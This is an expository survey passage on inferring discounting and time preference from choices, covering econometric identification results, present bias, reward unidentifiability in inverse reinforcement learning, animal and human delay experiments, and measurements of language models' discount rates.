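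As a result, more than one discount factor may fit the agent's choices. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with two options and three situations. Present utility is the same in the first two situations, but the agent's log-odds differ between them by 0.04. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.34, the agent's choices imply that the future value at stake differs by about 0.12 between those two situations. If the observer assumes 0.95, the choices imply a difference of about 0.04. Multiplying each difference by its discount factor gives about 0.04, so both factors explain the log-odds. The agent may therefore be discounting a larger difference heavily or a smaller one only slightly.

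Their main theorem is that an exclusion restriction usually leaves few candidate discount factors. If present utility is the same in two known situations, the discount factors that fit are isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any limit less than 1. The theorem requires either that the agent chooses differently in the two situations or that the next period's gain from having other options, measured as above, depends differently on its choice in each. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, later showed that the number of candidates is at most the number of situations.

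These results also assume that the agent discounts exponentially, that it correctly predicts what its actions lead to, and that the observer knows the distribution of the unseen influences. If the observer instead allows almost any distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits again, according to a proof by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that Abbring and Daljord cite.

An observer can shorten the list by finding a second exclusion restriction, because the true factor must satisfy both. Some decisions leave only one candidate from the start. In a study by Rust, a manager, Harold Zurcher, decides when to replace bus engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the value of replacing an engine does not depend on how far the old one has run. As a result, δ no longer affects the measurement of F, and only one factor fits, provided that running a bus costs the same at two known mileages.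 Abbring and Daljord call that assumption questionable for buses.

A fixed end to the task helps in a similar way. In the last period the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal its present utilities. If those utilities were the same one period earlier, any difference in its choices must come from considering the future, and at most one discount factor can explain it. Some choices, however, carry no information about discounting. A firm that can enter and leave a market without cost will do whatever is most profitable each year, whether or not its owners are patient.

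### Leaving a task until the deadline

A last-minute rush does not show that an agent lacks self-control. Heidhues and Strack reached this conclusion by studying agents with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives the present full weight and later periods the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... The parameter β measures present bias. When β is 1, the agent discounts exponentially, and a smaller β lowers the weight of all later periods relative to the present.

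In one of their examples, a fully patient, time-consistent agent has five days to do a task, and each day's payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. On the fifth day, it has to do the task whatever the payoff. On the fourth day, waiting is worth 0 on average, so the agent acts if the payoff is above 0, which happens half the time. On the third day, waiting is worth 0.25, because half the time the agent will act on the fourth day and get 0.5 on average, and otherwise it will wait and get 0 on average. It therefore acts on the third day only if the payoff is above 0.25, which happens 37.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the probability of acting is 30% on the second day and 26% on the first. The agent becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches because it has fewer chances left to get a better payoff.

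Present bias can produce the same pattern. In the three-day chore described earlier, an agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 makes the same choices as the time-consistent one. The expected effort from waiting is 4 units on the first day and 6 on the second, which the agent weighs as 2.8 and 4.2. Both weighted values lie between 2 and 10, so on either day the agent does the chore if it takes 2 units and waits if it takes 10.

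Heidhues and Strack prove that for any sequence of completion probabilities that never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of daily payoffs will make the agent follow that sequence exactly. This is true for almost any values of β and δ, whether the agent fully foresees its own bias or does not foresee it at all. Present bias changes how attractive waiting is, but a change in the payoffs can cancel the effect.

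The problem remains even when the observer knows a lot about the payoffs. Heidhues and Strack imagine a driver with ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 penalty. A time-consistent driver and one with β = 0.7 both have log-normally distributed costs, but the second driver's costs vary more. Their daily probabilities of paying differ by less than 1%, and both have just over a 50% chance of paying on the last day if they have not already paid.

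They also estimated β from the exact completion probabilities in the five-day example, where the true β is 1. They used the correct δ and the correct mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but assumed the wrong shape for the payoff distribution. The estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 depending on the shape assumed, which would wrongly suggest that the agent was present-biased. Some of the wrong shapes fitted the completion probabilities so closely that an analyst with ordinary, noisy data would have had no reason to doubt them.

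Further evidence can help if it directly measures the value of waiting, such as a daily record of how much the agent would give up to keep the task open. This amount should fall quickly as the days run out if the agent is waiting for a better payoff, but it falls more slowly if the agent is present-biased. Even this information does not narrow β down usefully in the five-day example, but it does with 20 days if the observer knows that δ is 1.

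### Present bias and long-run discounting

In principle, exclusion restrictions can usually separate β from δ. Abbring and colleagues study agents that foresee their own present bias, and show that two suitable restrictions normally leave a finite number of candidate pairs of β and δ. Exceptions arise when the two restrictions carry overlapping information. Without any restrictions, every pair fits the choices, given suitable utilities.

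Estimating the two parameters from real data is much harder. For example, one agent might have β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and another β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, with three periods each. In the second period, both give the third a weight of βδ, or 0.4, so their choices in that period can only reveal the product of the two parameters. In the first period, the first agent gives the three periods weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, while the second gives them weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32. Only the last weight differs, so an observer has to tell the agents apart by the small effect that third-period prospects have on first-period choices.

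Abbring and colleagues simulated a million agents with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They could recover both parameters from the exact choice probabilities. When they used 100 sets of simulated choices instead, the estimates of β and δ varied widely across sets, but their product stayed close to 0.4. Fitting an exponential discount function to the simulated choices gave a factor of 0.40, so an observer who assumed exponential discounting would report a precise figure that matched neither parameter.

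This affects how to read real estimates. Abbring and colleagues describe an earlier study of margarine purchases that found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. The study assumed that the price of a rival brand affects what shoppers expect to pay later but not how much they enjoy the brand they buy now. If shoppers discounted exponentially at that rate, an outcome four weeks away would count for less than 3% as much as the same outcome now. But much of the apparent discounting could be a single drop between this week and all later ones if the shoppers were present-biased.

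*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) proves a stronger result for agents that foresee their bias. Only one pair of β and δ fits the agent's choices if its utilities stay the same over time, the observer knows enough cases in which two choices have equal utility, and choices change enough from one period to the next. The observer also needs many periods, at least 14 when there are five possible situations. Tsubota then simulated 10,000 agents over 16 periods, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.85. The average estimates were close, at 0.89 and 0.83, but the standard errors were 0.15 and 0.20, so a typical estimate of β would be compatible with no present bias.

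Abbring and colleagues trace the difficulty to the evidence that exclusion restrictions supply. Present bias is distinguished by preference reversals, which these restrictions capture only indirectly. The researchers suggest basing identification on the reversals themselves or on an agent's willingness to restrict its own later options. That favours the commitment test described earlier over attempts to estimate β from ordinary choices.

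### Inferring preferences, beliefs and discounting together

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since its aim is to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Evans and colleagues define a large set of possible agents and calculate how probable each one is given the observed behaviour, rather than looking for a single best explanation.

Each possible agent has utilities for several restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, and a level of noise in its choices. It also has a type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated) and, if it discounts, a hyperbolic discounting parameter k. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where a higher α means less noise.

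The method then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible agent by the probability that such an agent would take the observed path. To represent temptation, Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a doughnut can be attractive at first and disappointing afterwards.

Suppose a character heads for the vegetarian café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way. Under this method, either the character's choices are very noisy or the character is naive. A naive character must value the café more than the doughnuts to have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when close to them. If another character takes a detour to the café instead, the café's utility must be balanced against k. If the utility were too low, the character would have gone for doughnuts, and if it were very high, the character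 could have safely walked past the shop.

In another test, the character went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the detour to the café on a third. A method that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The full method gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

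This is modest support for the method. The margin of error includes an even split, and agreement with human judges shows only that the method explains behaviour as people do. The character was a figure on a drawn map, so there was no true preference to check against. The 59% also depends on the prior, and it rises if the observer initially thinks very noisy choices are unlikely. When two explanations predict a path equally well, seeing the path does not change the odds the observer assumed at the start.

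### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

Skalse and Abate assume an observer who already knows the agent's discount function, how the agent handles changes in its own preferences, and the exact probability of every action in every situation. They ask which reward functions even this observer could not tell apart.

Let Q(s, a) be the value the agent places on taking action a in situation s, including the discounted rewards that follow. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(bQ(s, a)), where b controls the noise. These probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. With b = 1, an agent that values two actions at 3 and 1 picks the better one 88% of the time, and so does an agent that values them at 8 and 6.

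Their Theorem 6 covers sophisticated agents and Theorem 7 naive ones. In both cases, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that depends on the situation but not on the action. Every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, so the observer is left with one unknown number for each situation. Skalse and Abate have no matching result for resolute agents, whose behaviour in a situation can depend on how much time has passed.

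The ambiguity does not matter if the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment, because all the remaining reward functions predict the same behaviour. It becomes a problem when the observer combines the learned rewards with a different discount function. A designer might do this when building an assistant that learns a person's goals from impulsive choices and then pursues them more patiently.

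For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 chooses between a reward now and one four steps later, which it weights by 1/5. The table compares three pairs of rewards, with b = 1. The last two columns show what an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9, which weights the later reward by 0.656, would do with the same rewards.

| Reward now | Reward after four steps | Value of waiting (hyperbolic) | Takes reward now | Value of waiting (exponential) | Takes reward now |
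|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 73% | 3.28 | 22% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 73% | 6.56 | 3% |

The hyperbolic agent takes the early reward 73% of the time in all three cases, so an observer can't tell from this whether it has no interest in the later reward or values it more than three times as highly as the early one. An agent that discounted exponentially would usually take the early reward in the first case and nearly always wait in the third.

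The table follows the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof of Theorem 8. They add x to the early reward and x/d₁(t) to the later one, where d₁(t) is the weight the agent gives to a reward delayed by t. The agent then values both options x more, so its behaviour does not change. Under another discount function d₂, the later option gains x × d₂(t)/d₁(t) instead, so the difference in value between the two options changes.

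In general, if two discount functions d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay that can occur, there is an environment in which, for every reward function R₁, another reward function R₂ produces the same behaviour as R₁ under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂ (Theorem 8). Unless the observed agent discounts exponentially, R₁ and R₂ can even have different best policies for an exponential discounter.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 9 shows that the same trouble arises in nearly all environments where every episode has a limited length, so it isn't specific to this one. The theorem requires only that the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation, and that the two discount functions give different weights to a one-step delay.

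In the proof, Skalse and Abate add a reward for entering a situation and subtract a larger one for leaving it. Suppose entering adds 10 and leaving one step later subtracts 20. An agent that halves rewards one step away sees no net change, because 10 − 10 = 0. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the change is 10 − 18 = −8, which may be enough to make it stay away. Theorem 9 does not apply to the pair of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5, since both halve rewards one step away. Theorem 8 still applies because their weights differ at two steps (1/3 and 1/4).

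The theorems show that misleading reward functions exist, but not how often a learning method would choose one. A method with good prior assumptions about rewards might do well in practice, but its success would depend on those assumptions, because the misleading reward functions fit the observed behaviour as well as the true one does.

### What experimenters can do with AI agents

Economists usually have to find exclusion restrictions in insurance rules or shop prices, but experimenters who study AI agents can create them by changing a later reward and leaving everything else in the task alone. They can also run each version thousands of times on fresh copies of the agent, so that one trial does not influence the next.

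They can also change the environment to distinguish reward functions that produce the same choices in a single environment. If the later reward in the table comes after one step instead of four, the hyperbolic agent gives it a weight of 1/2. It would then take the early reward 73% of the time in the first case, 38% in the second and 12% in the third. This works only if the agent values the reward itself equally whenever it arrives.

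By changing both rewards, the experimenter can also estimate the discount factor without knowing how noisy the agent's choices are. Suppose one more unit of the early reward raises the log-odds of taking it by 2, and one more unit of the later reward lowers them by 1.8. The later unit has 90% of the effect of the early one, so the discount factor over that delay is 0.9. Here too the experimenter must assume that an extra unit is worth the same to the agent at both dates.

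The agent's beliefs are harder to control. The results on discount factors assume that the agent correctly predicts the consequences of its actions. If an experimenter raises the later reward by one unit but the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance of receiving the increase, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will lower its log-odds by 0.45. The experimenter would then infer a discount factor of 0.45, mistaking the agent's doubt for impatience. Tsubota reports that Yonghong An and colleagues showed how to recover an agent's beliefs from its choices, but they take the discount function as known.

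An AI agent may well doubt what it reads in a prompt, especially if it suspects a test. Experimenters therefore need separate evidence of its beliefs. They could let it see promised rewards arrive many times, or have it bet on whether the next one will arrive. They also need to check that a new description of the later reward doesn't make the earlier reward look better or worse, since that would violate the exclusion restriction.

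Even a perfectly controlled experiment cannot reveal preferences about delays it doesn't include, as the earlier example of bounded planning showed. To find out whether an agent cares about what happens after its task ends, an experimenter has to give it choices that it believes will have consequences beyond that point.

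## Experiments with animals and people

The identification theorems assume that an agent understands what each option leads to. Researchers who test animals can't assume this, because they can't explain the options to a monkey. When they checked, they found that some animals chose the larger-later option and then failed to wait for it. Others took the smaller-sooner option but may have been trying to get as much food as possible in the long run.

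These findings matter because many researchers use the choice task as a test of self-control. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, Van Baal, Walasek and colleagues collected 14 influential articles that make this link, and they argue that it is a mistake. They see impulsivity as a lack of reflection and self-control as a way of handling temptation, and they distinguish both from caring about the future. For example, a compulsive saver may need self-control to spend money on a dentist, and a hurried participant may pick the larger, later sum without thinking about the delay.

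### Choosing to wait and continuing to wait

Waiting for a reward involves delay choice, which is choosing a later reward over an immediate one, and delay maintenance, which is continuing to wait while the early reward stays within reach. Putting money into a pension that is locked until retirement requires only delay choice, whereas sticking to a diet with a cake in the fridge also requires delay maintenance.

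Addessi, Paglieri and colleagues (2013), in *Delay choice versus delay maintenance*, tested whether the usual tasks for measuring delay choice and delay maintenance give the same results. They gave capuchin monkeys the standard choice task with food, in which an animal cannot change its mind once it has chosen. The same monkeys also did an accumulation task, in which the food within reach grows over time. Taking any food ends the trial, so the monkey has to leave the growing pile alone to get the full amount.

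The researchers found only limited evidence that monkeys who did well on one task also did well on the other. *Delay choice vs. delay maintenance*, Addessi's short summary of this work, reports 18 animals and no significant correlation. With so few animals, a correlation has to be about 0.47 or larger to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between the two abilities.

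Parrish et al. (2018) compared two tests of delay maintenance: the accumulation task and an exchange task in which a monkey must hold a piece of food without eating it and later trade it for something better. Capuchins' scores on the two tasks did not correlate significantly, although both require an animal to resist food it could eat at once. The weak link between choosing and waiting may therefore partly reflect features specific to each task.

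### Monkeys that chose to wait and then ate

A stronger test, the hybrid delay task, puts both parts in a single trial. The monkey first chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. If it chooses the larger one, the food arrives piece by piece within its reach, and deliveries stop as soon as it eats. If the options are two pieces now or six delivered one at a time, a monkey that chooses the six but eats the first piece when it arrives gets one piece instead of two, even though its choice would have counted as self-control in the standard task.

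*The hybrid delay task* (Paglieri, Focaroli and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 capuchins from two laboratories and found that they often chose the delayed reward and then did not wait for it. The monkeys improved with experience, which suggests that some early failures came from not knowing how the task worked.

The failures have at least two possible explanations. A monkey may really prefer six pieces when it chooses and then change its mind when food is in front of it, like the naive agent that buys a gym membership and then doesn't use it. Or it may have reached for the bigger pile without considering the delay. *Capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) let lesser rewards pass them by* (Bramlett, Perdue and colleagues, 2012) describes evidence that supports the second explanation. In one kind of experiment, an animal receives the larger amount of food only if it points to the smaller one. Capuchins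 kept pointing to the larger amount, and corrective training made no difference for half of them.

A monkey that habitually reaches for the larger pile of food would choose the larger, delayed option because it *lacks* self-control. Another experiment replaced the food on display with tokens that capuchins could exchange for food. The monkeys chose the larger, delayed option less often with tokens than with food, although tokens should make waiting easier if the sight of food makes animals impatient. The sight of the larger pile had apparently been attracting them to it.

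Bramlett and colleagues made the delay visible by placing two pieces of food on a slowly turning tray. The monkey could see both approaching but could take only one. Each trial lasted the same time whichever piece it took. The test began with carrot followed by banana and became harder in stages. In the last stage, 11 grams of banana were within reach from the start and 22 grams arrived about ten seconds later. Some trials presented the larger piece first, to check that the monkeys hadn't just learned to wait for whatever came second.

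Five of the eight monkeys reached the last stage, and they waited in 48 of 52 trials. The other three had dropped out after taking the first piece in 20 of 20 trials, so the high success rate applies only to the five that passed the earlier stages. Still, the experiment shows that some capuchins can leave food alone for a few seconds when they can see that something better is coming.

Results from other species are more favourable to the choice task. Chimpanzees that chose the larger reward in the hybrid task then waited through long delays while it accumulated. Researchers have also adapted the task for people, who receive one virtual coin a minute for up to 16 minutes a round and can stop at any time. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* reports that participants in an earlier study showed a consistent pattern of choosing to wait and then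 waiting. Virtual coins are probably less tempting than a peanut in front of a hungry monkey, so this result may not extend to stronger temptations.

*Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013) argues that giving up partway through a wait can be a sensible response to what a person believes about the delay, so it does not always show a lack of self-control either. Suppose half of all waits last one minute and the other half last 20 minutes, and a person thinks the reward is worth an average wait of 12 minutes. At the start, the expected wait is 10.5 minutes, so the person waits. If nothing has arrived after a minute, they learn that this is one of the long waits, with 19 minutes left, and they leave even though their preferences haven't changed.

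### The pause after the reward

Choosing the smaller-sooner option can be just as misleading. Animal experiments repeat the choice many times, so an animal that takes the quick reward could start the next trial sooner and earn more per minute. To prevent this, experimenters usually add a pause after each reward, with a longer pause after the early reward. Every trial then lasts equally long, so choosing the larger reward always earns more per minute.

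This works only if the animal takes the pause into account. Benjamin Hayden's review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* argues that animals often don't fully do so. They may be trying to maximise their long-run intake, with little or no discounting, but have learned incorrectly how long each option takes.

Suppose an animal can have 2 units of juice after 1 second or 3 units after 6 seconds, and each trial lasts 10 seconds in total.

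| | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Juice | 2 | 3 |
| Wait before the reward | 1 s | 6 s |
| Pause after the reward | 9 s | 4 s |
| True rate per second | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Rate if the animal ignores the pause | 2/1 = 2.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Rate if it expects a 6.5 s pause either way | 2/7.5 = 0.27 | 3/12.5 = 0.24 |

An animal that ignores the pause takes the small reward, because that seems to bring in juice four times as fast. The last row shows that an animal can make the same mistake even when it knows the average length of the pause, if it doesn't realize that the pause depends on its choice. That rule is unusual, and an animal would be unlikely to meet it in the wild.

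Such an animal also looks exactly like a hyperbolic discounter. If it expects a pause of b seconds whatever it chooses, it values a reward r after a delay D at

r / (D + b) = (1/b) × r / (1 + D/b).

The factor 1/b is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/b. An experimenter who fitted a discount curve to the choices of the animal in the last row would find k = 0.15 per second and conclude that a reward loses half its value in 6.5 seconds, even though the animal doesn't discount at all.

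*Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (Pearson, Hayden and Platt, 2010) tested this idea with two rhesus macaques. The monkeys chose between bars on a screen by looking at them. A coloured stripe on each bar showed the amount of juice, the length above the stripe showed the wait before the juice, and the length below it showed the pause afterwards. In the standard version, the screen went blank once the juice arrived, while in the cued version the bar kept shrinking until the pause ended.

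With a blank screen, the monkeys had k values of 0.48 and 0.22 per second, so juice lost half its value in roughly two to five seconds. By the formula above, animals that did not discount would behave this way if they expected pauses of about 2.1 and 4.5 seconds, which is plausible in trials that lasted 5.25 or 6.5 seconds. When the bar showed the pause, juice took between 10 and 20 seconds to lose half its value.

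The monkeys earned 89% and 92% of the available juice in the standard version, and 96% and 93% in the cued one. Even a monkey that chose at random would have earned about 89%, because the two amounts on offer were always neighbours on a scale of five. Discounting did not differ between the two versions while the researchers alternated them within sessions. It dropped only when every trial in a session showed the pause, and rose again when the researchers returned to the blank screen. The monkeys seem to have learned gradually from a whole set of trials, rather than using the extra information as soon as it appeared.

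Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, made the pause the same after both rewards and varied it between 0 and 10 seconds. The length of the pause affected how steeply the monkeys seemed to discount, as it would if they were maximising their rate of intake. But the pause that best explained their choices was always shorter than the real one.

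Researchers disagree about why. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* objects that animals judge short intervals too accurately for a simple timing error to explain the result, and that earlier experiments found a less clear effect of the pause. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* attributes the result to attention, proposing that animals track time more precisely before a reward, when they have more control over the outcome, than during the pause, when they have little to gain from precision.

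*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane et al., 2019) supports ordinary discounting instead. Rats collected shrinking rewards from one place until they decided to travel to a fresh one. A longer pause after each reward makes staying less worthwhile, so a rat that notices the pause should leave sooner. Eight rats left about 1.4 trials earlier when the pause was 12 seconds than when it was 3 seconds. Rats generally stay too long in such tasks. If they underestimated the pause, a longer one should have made this error worse, but it did not. A model in which the rats discounted future rewards best explained their foraging.

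The macaques and the rats did different tasks, so each account may be right about the animals it describes. An experimenter who finds a high k in a repeated task still has to show that the subject knew how long each choice would take from start to finish.

### How much the subject wants the reward

Whether a subject waits also depends on how much more it values the larger reward. A person who can eat only two chocolates today has no reason to wait for four, however patient they are. The same person might wait for twice as much money, because they can use the extra money. A researcher who compared the two choices might conclude that people are more impatient about food, when the person had little use for extra chocolate.

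*Is it patience or motivation?* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people behaved differently with food than with money because of how much they wanted more of each reward, not how much they disliked waiting. It recommends measuring this baseline motivation before interpreting choices that involve a delay. One way is to offer the small and large amounts with no delay on either. If a subject often takes the small amount even then, its refusal to wait for the large one is weak evidence about its patience.

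Two of the monkeys that Bramlett and colleagues tested with the rotating tray waited for banana in most trials when the first piece of food was carrot. When the first piece was also banana, neither waited once in 20 trials, although the second piece was four times as large. Their earlier waiting may have shown mainly that they liked banana better than carrot.

Motivation may also explain why patience for one reward sometimes fails to predict patience for another. In *Time Discounting for Primary and Monetary Rewards*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) measured people's discount rates for money and for chocolate. The two rates were correlated overall, but not among people who disliked chocolate and were not hungry. They take this as support for the choice task, because the two rates were related when people wanted both rewards.

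A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 low-income high school students in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. Students with more present bias for one tended to have more for the other (the correlation was moderate). The choice task therefore seems to measure something about a person that affects choices across kinds of reward, but the correlation does not show whether this is time preference, self-control or skill at imagining the future.

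### Patience and planning

Another experiment looked at that last possibility by comparing people's patience with their ability to plan. Researchers in New York gave 494 people 102 choices between getting $1–$85 the same day and getting $10–$95 after 4–180 days. They paid each person for one randomly selected choice and recorded how long every decision took.

They then fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until it clearly favours one. In this model, patience can come from a bias towards the later reward that exists before the person considers the offer, as when someone follows a rule of taking any later sum above $50. It can also come from the drift rate, which is how quickly evidence builds up in favour of the better option as the person considers the offer. Patient people scored higher on both. The correlation with the logarithm of k, where a higher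 k means less patience, was −0.52 for bias and −0.85 for the drift rate.

To measure planning, the researchers had 32 of these people play 200 rounds of a game about space travel. In each round, the player chose one of two spaceships. Each ship flew to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. There the player chose one of two aliens, which might hand over treasure. Each alien's odds of giving treasure changed slowly during the game.

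The informative rounds are those in which a ship flies to the planet it visits less often and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will choose the same ship again, while one who uses knowledge of the routes will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists call the first approach model-free and the second model-based, and the researchers estimated how much each person relied on the model-based approach.

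| Measure of patience | Correlation with model-based planning |
|---|---|
| Share of later rewards chosen | 0.38 |
| Drift rate | 0.33 |
| Bias towards the later reward | 0.12 |
| Logarithm of k | −0.07 |

The researchers conclude that planning and patience both involve thinking through future outcomes, and that this connection is hard to see in the standard measure k because k mixes this process with fixed habits of choice. This could explain why earlier studies of planning and discounting reached conflicting results. It also fits the theory that noisy foresight can look like impatience.

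The evidence is at most suggestive. A correlation of 0.33 means the drift rate accounts for about 11% of the variation in planning. The reported p-value of 0.033 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test with 32 people would give about 0.07. A sample this small can't measure either correlation precisely, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.12 doesn't establish that planning is linked to one route and not the other. The evidence-gathering model also predicted people's choices no better than the hyperbolic formula did. The researchers left out people who almost always chose the same kind of reward, so the results may not apply to the most and least patient people.

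### Controls for a better test

Experimenters can check for several of these problems in the same session as the choice task. Pearson and colleagues began every session with three sets of 50 simple trials. In the first set, the delays were equal and only the amounts of juice differed, which tested whether the monkeys could recognise the larger reward and wanted it. In the other two, the amounts of juice were equal, and only the wait differed in one set and only the pause in the other, which tested whether the monkeys could read the bars. The monkeys chose correctly more than 90% of the time in all three sets.

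These controls are necessary but not sufficient. The monkeys that could tell a short pause from a long one still seemed to neglect the pause when it was hidden during the main task. So an experimenter also needs to show the full length of each option during the test, or let the subject experience it often enough to learn it.

Testing delay maintenance requires an early reward that stays available after the choice. In an experiment described in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one after 4, 7 or 10 seconds. The small reward stayed on the screen during the wait, and they could switch to it at any time. In some trials, they could also remove the small reward before choosing, which adds the commitment test described earlier.

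## Language models asked to choose between money now and money later

An experimenter can state both sums and both delays to a language model in a sentence, without the training trials that a monkey needs. Because the model is never paid and never has to wait, its answers can show which option it picks but not whether it would keep waiting with the early reward within reach. Since 2023, researchers have put such questions to dozens of models. Some estimated discount rates are below 4% a year, while others are well above the rates found in people.

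### From answers to a discount rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it later. The delay ran from 1 to 60 months and the multiple from 0.5 to 30. Each question was a forced choice in which the model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders, because order can affect a model's answer.

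A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the useful figure is the share of its answers that favour waiting. At any given delay, this share should rise as the later sum grows. The researchers fitted a logistic function to it, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(m − M))).

Here m is the multiple on offer, and b measures how sharply the model switches from one option to the other. M is the indifference point for a given delay, the multiple at which the model would choose each option half the time. The weight of a dollar at that delay is then 1/M.

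Repeating this for every delay gives a series of weights, and the last step is to fit a discount function to them. In the table's invented example, both functions match the weight at one year, but only the hyperbolic one matches the other weights.

| Delay | Indifference point M | Weight (1/M) | Exponential, factor 0.67 a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
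| 3 years | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic discount function fit the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential one fit them poorly. Their main analysis included only models with a consistent discount curve. Among those models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

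### The first estimates

The earliest studies found models to be less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number 1 to 36 months later. They set the larger number to give annual interest of 5% to 200%.

GPT-3.5's choices depended on the length of the delay but not on the interest rate. When the larger reward came a year after the smaller one, the model was no more likely to choose it at 3,000 tokens than at 1,050. No discount rate describes these choices, because any discounter would wait for a large enough sum. The model could distinguish the amounts, since its choices did depend on them when both rewards arrived at the same time.

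GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its discount rates were much higher than those in earlier studies of people, which were all below 100% a year. It was more patient when asked to reason before answering, but still less patient than people.

Goli and Singh also asked their questions in 22 languages. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe future events without a future tense. Some research on people has found that speakers of these languages save and plan more. A model with a single attitude to time would have no obvious reason to become more or less patient when the language changes. The models may have been repeating patterns from their training text in each language. However, GPT also translated the questions, and differences between the translations may have affected the answers.

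In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) first checked whether each of nine models could do the task. To pass, a model had to prefer some money to none and value a payment less the later it came. Only three passed. The researchers then had these three choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They fitted the hyperbolic function to the answers and found that all three models discounted more steeply than people.

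### Newer models

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could have $100 right now or a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The model had to explain its reasoning. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order.

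The researchers looked for the interest rate that best matched the model's choices, instead of fitting a logistic curve. A perfectly consistent chooser with a rate of 5% always takes $100 now if the sum offered in a year is below about $105, and always waits if it is above. For each possible rate, the researchers calculated how far the model's answers were from those of a consistent chooser, and they reported the rate with the smallest mismatch. They also reported a reliability score, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent model and falls as the mismatch grows.

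A model might give a strange rate because it is bad at arithmetic. To check, the researchers added a sentence stating the annual interest rate the user wanted it to apply, from 1% to 20%, and asked about sums just above and below the correct cutoff. At 5% over one year, for example, the model should refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107. All 15 models given this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

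Fourteen of the 16 models had overall rates between 3.8% and 7.5% a year. The table gives the rates for eight models at each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
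| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

Apart from Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate for one month, these rates are all lower than the 19% a year that Thaler's respondents implied even for a ten-year delay. The studies of 2023 and 2024 suggested the opposite. Part of the change may come from the question, since a survey participant paid in tokens is in a different position from an assistant looking after a user's money. Separating this effect from differences between the models would require asking old and new models the same question.

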